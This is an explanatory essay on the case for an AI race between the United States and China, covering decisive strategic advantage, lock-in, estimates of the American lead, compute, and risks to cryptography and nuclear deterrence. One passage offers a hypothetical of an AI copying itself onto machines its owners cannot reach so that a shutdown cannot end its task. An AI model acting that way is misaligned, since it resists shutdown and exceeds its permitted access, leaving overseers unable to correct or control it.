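# Decisive AI advantage in autocratic hands, the pressure to race, and how agreements could reduce it

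## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its development of artificial intelligence (AI) and accepts more risk because it fears that the other side will be first. The main argument for racing is that the first country to build AI far more capable than any human might be able to dominate every other country, and if that country were an autocracy, its dominance might be permanent. Many officials and company leaders, most of them American, conclude that democracies have to win. Critics answer that racing raises the odds of war and of humans losing control of AI altogether.

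The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many parts of the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before it had political influence. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, dates the rise of the case for racing to 2024, when widely read essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, called for an American or democratic lead. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

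### Capability and leads

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could do a programmer's or an accountant's whole job, while a less capable system helps with parts of it. Definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) requires only that it can automate most human tasks.

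Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A superintelligence working on missile defence could produce designs that no human team would have found, and people might struggle to understand why they worked. The case for racing is clearest for superintelligence, though politicians and companies often say "AGI" when they make it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case inventing it first would matter much less.

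A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. If an American company finishes a model in January and no Chinese company matches it until August, the lead is seven months. One source of a lead is compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, which analysts count in chips or arithmetic operations. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, five times China's 15 percent. An advantage in compute does not convert into months of lead at any fixed rate.

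Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. For example, a model might find a more efficient way to train models, and its successor might then find the next improvement sooner. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. Proponents of racing expect this loop to turn a short lead into an unbeatable one, but this is much disputed.

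### Dominance, and what might follow it

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. The book defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country that could beat any single rival, but not all of them combined, would not meet this standard. Neither would a country that could destroy its rivals but not rule them. Russia, for example, could devastate American cities with nuclear weapons but cannot dictate American policy. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have given its holder world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

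Clear historical examples of a decisive advantage are hard to find. Readers of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. One reader thought the United States could have used its monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 to dominate the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

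A successful bid for domination would produce a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton may exist once somebody has used a decisive strategic advantage, but a country with the advantage could in principle leave others alone. Bostrom's 2014 book points to the temptation to use it. In a line that *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes, the frontrunner would have the opportunity to "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

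A singleton could be a democratic world republic as easily as a world dictatorship. A benign one would be attractive because a single top authority could end arms races, but a bad one would be hard to correct. Bostrom lists what ordinarily limits the damage when one state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, people leave, and ideas arrive from better-run places. None of these remedies would be available under a singleton, because they all come from outside the state and a singleton would have nothing outside it.

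This is why people fear lock-in, in which a political order becomes so stable that nobody inside or outside it can change it. An example would be a world government that read every message and arrested the organisers of a protest before they met. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. People fear lock-in most under an autocratic regime, meaning a government whose rulers can't be removed by elections or checked by independent courts. American proponents of racing usually have China in mind. Segal describes its Communist Party as commanding the country's AI effort, setting long-term strategy and steering private firms towards the government's goals.

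All of this assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. Even an AI with no hostility towards anyone might copy itself onto machines its owners cannot reach if its task were to keep a service running, because a shutdown would end the task. Amadori and colleagues, who sort expert opinion into schools, find that those who expect the winner to dominate and those who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

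### The five claims

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique of American strategy, Graylin summarizes Washington's argument that the United States is in a decisive race for AGI, that the winner's advantage is permanent, and that the only rational course is to accelerate as hard as possible while denying China chips. This summary omits the fear of autocracy. With that fear included, the argument has five claims.

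1. Superintelligence is achievable soon.
2. The first country to reach it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An autocratic holder would use that advantage to dominate other countries and entrench itself.
4. A rival can prevent this only by being first.
5. So the rival must race.

Claim 1 has to hold within the period governments plan for, since few would reorganise national policy around a machine expected in a century. Segal writes that superintelligence could come within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and compute, as many leaders of the top AI companies believe they will; other researchers are more sceptical. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have quickly moved to earlier dates since then.

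In claim 2, superintelligence leads to dominance through the economy. AI automates most labour, growth and invention accelerate, and a country far ahead in both converts its wealth and technology into military strength. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for this. The military gain must come extremely fast or all at once, because other states could match a gradual one with projects of their own. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because no one can dominate a country that can still credibly threaten retaliation. Ordinary military superiority is not enough. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the governments it wanted although its opponents were far weaker. The form of the advantage is also unsettled, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions whether propaganda and superhuman persuasion could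 achieve control without weapons.

Claim 3 holds only if the regime keeps control of its AI, wants to dominate others, and can make its rule last. How much more a proponent of racing must show depends on the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish an appeal to national self-interest from a moral appeal. The first requires only that a hostile state with such power would be a grave threat to one's own country. The second also requires that the world would be much better off if one's own country won.

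Much of the argument depends on claim 4, which is false if any other course would stop an autocracy from dominating. An agreement that both sides could check might do so, as might a credible threat of sabotage or the follower's ability to copy or steal enough to stay close behind. The urgency disappears if the autocracy is not trying to build superintelligence. The argument also assumes that being first makes a country safe, which is false if the winner loses control of its own system or provokes an attack along the way.

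The conclusion, claim 5, follows only if racing is still the best choice after other countries react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races when its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Mateusz adds that both countries can lose by racing, even when one of them gains power relative to its rival.

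### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Somebody can accept claims 1 to 3 and still think that racing is a mistake. Katzke and Futerman deliberately argue this way, granting that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that if Chinese and Russian leaders believe the same things, an American project threatens their survival and gives them a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that built it if control failed. Both sides would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it believed that the other would. An agreement with reliable checks would then be another way to prevent an autocrat's dominance, and claim 4 would be false.

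Claim 5 can also fail if losing control of superintelligence would be much worse than losing to the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice with a winner's advantage that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all, and a separate harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. That harm can exceed 1, since human extinction may be far worse than any strategic defeat. Suppose, for illustration, that losing to the rival does 1 unit of harm and losing control does 5. If racing cuts the chance of losing to the rival by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by 10, it prevents 0.2 units of expected harm but adds 0.5, so the country does better to hold back. If losing control were only as harmful as losing to the rival, racing would add just 0.1 units, and the country would do better to race.

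So even if the first three claims are true, the last two may be true or false. They are most plausible when a rival will race whatever anyone else does and no agreement could bind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede that it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

### Who the rivals are

The argument is usually made about the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume produced by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania with the research organisation RAND, predicts that the race between leading AI powers, especially these two, will intensify. The reasoning applies equally well to other rivals. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one between the superpowers and one among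 about five companies. A chief executive can make the same five claims about a reckless competitor instead of an autocratic regime.

Leaders in Beijing can reason the same way. From their point of view, the United States is the state that might gain a decisive advantage and use it, and Katzke and Futerman note that American calls for overwhelming military superiority give China and Russia clear reason to worry. A government that fears domination can reason this way whatever it thinks of tyranny. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could therefore set off the Chinese effort that the programme's advocates cite to justify it.

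Anyone judging the argument first needs to know how far ahead the leading country is now and whether its rival is racing at all. They then need to ask whether a lead of that size would be decisive, and what an autocratic winner could do with it that a democratic winner would not. After that, they can consider when fear of losing makes states race, and weigh the case for racing against the case for restraint. The choice of response depends on all of these judgements. A country might keep its lead and use some of it to slow down, threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, or agree on limits with its rival. If they agreed on limits, each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

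## Estimating how far ahead a country is and whether its rival is racing

The United States is ahead of China in AI, by four to nine months in late 2026 according to most broad comparisons of released models. Its lead in chips is far larger. It is harder to tell whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because some Chinese companies name that as their goal while the government's published plans are mostly about using AI in the economy.

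### Comparing released models

Analysts usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and the choice of benchmark can change how far ahead a model appears to be. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted the results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Those 35 included no tests of cyberattack skills and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Treating any one of these results as a measure of a country's overall lead is probably the most common error in public discussion of the subject.

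A difference in scores also has to be converted into time, which can be done in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to match the leader's best one today. scaling01 put K3 about five months behind by the first method. By the second, Chinese labs would match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026.

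The five-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, built by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The index assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 percent. Epoch AI fits this formula to all the known scores together, so it can compare models that have not taken the same tests. On this index, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap of four to 14 months.

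On another popular index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found K3 only a month and a half behind. That index gives most of its weight to coding and to tasks in which a model works as an agent. If each index's trend continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

The first forecast was soon out of date. By 8 December 2026 every model in the Artificial Analysis top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. But the top American score had also risen seven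 points in little more than a month, while the top Chinese score had risen one. Earlier reports gave the gap as a percentage, which can't be converted into a lead in months. Two months before the Huxiu article, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May.

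Government testers measure particular dangerous skills. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint American and British study, measured among other things how often a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

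That is a wide gap in scores, but in months it is similar to the others. In July AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were level with closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has since broadly held, with a Moonshot model from October matching an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure with a different method. The score gap was so wide in July because American models had made unusually large jumps in the spring. A five-month lead can therefore mean a large or small difference in capability, depending on how much the leading models improved in those months.

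### Models that outsiders have not tested

All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. The analyst scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the first partners did. scaling01 suspects that American labs have been holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons knowledge is unclear. If so, the true American lead is longer than public models suggest. Longer safety testing in American labs might add another month to the lead.

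Chinese labs also seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay published in May, so any correction for unreleased models may apply to both countries. The essay put American models "at least several months ahead". Anthropic has an interest in how the rivalry is seen, because it sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China.

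### Counting compute

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the conversion as dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. This compares only theoretical speed and leaves out differences in memory and software, both of which favour Nvidia at present.

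Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, then worked out how much heat the site could shed and so how much electricity its computers could use. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many.

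For national production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) combines these figures and puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) is much broader and maps over 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds.

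| What the comparison covers | Date | China | United States | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, Huawei and Nvidia (Epoch AI) | 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | under 4% |
| One large site each, Horinger and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | November 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million | 7% |
| Share of the world's AI cluster performance (Segal) | May 2025 | 15% | 75% | 20% |
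| Power capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | 2026 | over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | about 43% |

The first row doesn't measure China's share of compute, because Huawei is only one Chinese chipmaker, Chinese companies also use foreign chips, Nvidia sells worldwide, and the row leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The last row is too broad, because it includes ordinary servers and counts a watt that powers an old chip the same as a watt that powers a new one. But it does reflect a real Chinese strength. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of electricity supply that could help China narrow the gap.

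Electricity will not soon make up for China's disadvantage in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip, limits Huawei's production now, but the chips' weaker performance will matter more later.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

A country with a fifth of its rival's compute can be less than a year behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader puts four times as much compute into its best model each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a fifth of the compute is behind by log 5 / log 12 of a year, or about eight months. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, it is about 16 months behind. This partly explains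 how a country with much less compute can stay close, as long as it really does have the same methods. A lab can also concentrate its compute on one model, while much of the American compute serves customers.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the cause American officials stress most. A Chinese lab might put millions of questions to an American model and train its own model on the answers, or use the American model to grade its own model's work. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in talks in July as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, November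 2026). This is partly right, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

It is unclear how much distillation helps Chinese labs. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap is narrow, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 looked for evidence of distillation in the data and found that measured progress at Chinese labs had outpaced American progress since some time between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than going first, or a habit of training for well-known tests. Distillation is also limited because a lab can copy only from models it can access. If American companies withhold their best systems or block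 suspicious accounts, the gap should widen, and Huxiu lists such blocking among the reasons it has.

Smuggling and stockpiling help China get AI hardware. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processor parts from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled before controls tightened or smuggled afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smugglers also bring in finished chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That would be several thousand chips, far fewer than Huawei makes, but nobody knows how many such networks go undetected.

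Chinese companies can also rent the chips they cannot buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no caps apply to remote use of American chips, even the advanced Blackwell generation. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so rentals could add a little or a lot to China's compute. This is the biggest gap in estimates of Chinese compute, because a count of chips inside China leaves rentals out.

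Ideas spread more easily than chips. Researchers publish papers, and some companies release open weights that anyone can study. Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something can be done. OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length in the third quarter of 2024 without disclosing the full method, and DeepSeek had its own, R1, by January 2025. Espionage could shorten the delay further. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Stealing a finished model would matter much more, because the thief would immediately catch up with the victim. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

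The compute gap still puts China at a disadvantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the American advantage in total compute would still matter. Chinese models did not catch up. In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek's newest model scored 145. The argument about compute holds up better, because even if two countries have equally good models, one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. Compute may also matter more for progress as AI does more of the research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. But American chip sales could narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that sales of three million H200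 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, so any forecast of the gap depends partly on American export policy. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) estimated that China could lag by up to nine months as controls and blocks on distillation take effect.

### Use in industry and the army

A country can have the best model and make poor use of it. There is no accepted index of deployment, and the available figures are incomplete. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users by September 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and Huxiu argues that Chinese companies are still ahead in industrial and consumer applications. Anthropic replies that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed ones, but concedes that China could make up for weaker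 models by bringing them into its economy and security services faster.

Even less is public about how armies use AI. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases don't show how well the systems work in the field, and no published figures allow a comparison with American forces. This gap matters to anyone worried about domination, because a country would have to use its models militarily to turn a lead in AI into a lead in power.

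### What China is trying to build

China wants to be good at AI, but that doesn't mean it is racing. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Anthropic estimates that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

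The government's own plans, however, emphasize adoption. The "AI+" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. Chinese developers must also register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment that covers political content, which would be an odd requirement if the government wanted them to race at full speed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Even Anthropic, which argues that democracies must stay ahead, describes AI+ and robotics as high priorities for Beijing.

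China's spending on chips is consistent with either racing or not racing. At Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for a Huawei chip and $40,000 for an Nvidia one, Huawei's output in 2026 is worth some $30 billion and Nvidia's about $240 billion. We might expect a government to spend more if it thought the future of the world depended on reaching superintelligence first. But Huawei cannot make many more chips at any price while memory is short, so the low figure may reflect limited supply rather than a decision not to race. Official enthusiasm for AI applications is ambiguous for the same reason, since a sensible government short of chips would favour them even if it wanted to race.

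Chinese researchers and executives mostly seem to expect China to stay behind the United States. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that industry leaders were playing down their chances of overtaking the United States. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years below 20 percent. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese labs worry about chips and that researchers are increasingly concerned about safety. This concern has not yet changed practice much. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. That could be because racing has made the labs careless, or because the industry is young and its safety habits are weak.

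On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, while a few Chinese companies want superintelligence. This judgement rests on published plans and visible behaviour, so it could miss a secret programme. It could also go out of date quickly. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst described China as "still sharpening our swords" while its opponent had mounted a Gatling gun.

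### How the race became the accepted story

If there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, American politicians' confidence that it is needs another explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of such a race went well beyond the evidence about China. In *When the chips are down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim describe technology companies as "power brokers" in the "AI race". Rendall and colleagues cite that work when they write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

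Companies with different policy aims find the race with China useful. A company that wants fewer rules can say that rules will hand victory to China. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and the Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Anthropic uses the rivalry to argue for tighter chip controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants to sell chips to China, said in November 2025 that China was going to win.

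Anthropic could profit from chip controls and still be right about the Chinese government. But when an official hears the same warning from several companies, those warnings do not independently confirm each other, and none of them is evidence about what Beijing has decided.

A related error is to infer intent from capability. Moonshot is a private company with customers and investors, so it would want strong models even if China were not racing, but American commentators often take its strong releases as proof that China is. Better evidence would be a change that makes little commercial sense, such as the state merging rival labs, exempting them from its own rules or moving most of the country's best chips to one site. Horinger held only about 11 percent of the stock of Huawei's main 2025 chip by August 2026. Chinese labs' shift towards secrecy would be a warning sign if the state had ordered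 it, but a lab may stop giving away its best model simply because it wants to charge for it.

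## Judging whether an AI lead would be decisive

A lead of a few months in AI would probably not let any country dominate a nuclear-armed rival today. The leading country would first have to turn better AI into weapons, sensors or wealth, which usually takes years. This could change if AI began to improve itself so fast that a few months' lead became a huge gap in capability, or if AI gave a country a way to gain power without building much.

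In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls a similar claim by Amodei "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination and why models should matter more than manufacturing, energy or logistics.

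### How months become a gap in capability

Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is L months behind. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a six-month lead, the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, if capability doubles yearly, and 2^6, or 64, if it doubles monthly. The table gives the same calculation for leads of four to nine months, the range of most current estimates of the American lead.

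| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 512 times |

AI leads are usually measured in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a 2025 estimate that better software alone doubles effective compute about every six months, and that automated AI research would cut this to one or two months. If it doubled every month, a six-month lead would be a 64-fold advantage in effective compute, as large as a three-year lead gives now, though this would not mean 64 times the military power.

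If both countries stay on the same path, the gap is also temporary. The follower enters the period of fast progress six months after the leader, and catches up six months after the leader's progress slows. A leader that wants lasting dominance has to use its advantage before then.

Huxiu puts the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude models at 26 percent, which suggests that AI has started to speed up its own development. But a lab could hand a quarter of its research to models and still advance no faster than before if the remaining work limited its pace. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts.

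Sceptics about rapid self-improvement point to the parts of research that more intelligence can't speed up. An AI might design a hundred experiments in an hour and then wait weeks for the chips to run them. Suppose that thinking and programming take two thirds of research time and experiments take the rest. Even if AI makes the thinking and programming instantaneous, research goes only three times as fast. To go from doubling every six months to doubling every month, a lab needs a sixfold gain, so whatever AI can't speed up must take no more than a sixth of the time now. Choosing experiments better would help, but in this example it would have to cut the time spent on them by at least half.

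Physical production is slower still. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the Perry World House volume, assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely once it arrives. But Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the AI researchers in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

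Monthly doubling seems most plausible for software running on existing chips, for a limited time. So for each route to dominance, it matters whether the leader could finish building what it needed before the follower caught up or deployed a countermeasure.

### Cyber operations and codebreaking

Cyber attack is the fastest route to a decisive advantage because it needs no factory. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. A very short lead could be enough to do something like this to a rival's communications, since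 a rival cannot prepare for a weakness it doesn't know about.

AI also helped attack an older cipher, RSA, which is secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two teams using AI coding agents raised the public factoring record from 829 bits to 862 and then 896 in September. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

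According to Digg's summary of an early December New York Times report, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

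So far, these cases give little evidence of a lasting advantage. HAWK was not in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. The two factoring teams worked for different companies, used different models and adapted existing open-source software, so a competitor could follow quickly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A secret break of a widely used cipher would be far more serious, because its victims would have to update or replace every device that relied on the cipher and would not know they needed to.

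Nuclear forces are better protected than ordinary networks. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, points out that their command systems are already largely air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks) and that states could separate them more thoroughly. Where links must use radio, operators could also encrypt messages with printed tables of random codes, which no codebreaking can defeat if the tables stay secret and nobody reuses them. Printing the tables and training crews might take months, but neither requires advanced AI. An attack on a command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

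Conventional forces have less protection. Fearon accepts that a country able to disable a rival's military communications while removing every intruder from its own could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. But if both sides have strong cyber weapons, each has reason to doubt that its own systems will work, which may make both more reluctant to start a war.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

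In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that has kept superpowers from total war. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. No one can safely invade North Korea, for example, even though its economy is tiny and its population is about 7 percent the size of America's.

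To escape this, a leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Most concern about a first strike involves submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers, which survive by hiding. AI might find them by combining faint signals from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors.

The attack would then have to succeed against everything at once. Suppose a rival has 12 missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. At 99 percent each, it is still only about 89 percent, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Fearon stresses that even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the real odds, because no one can rehearse such an attack at full scale.

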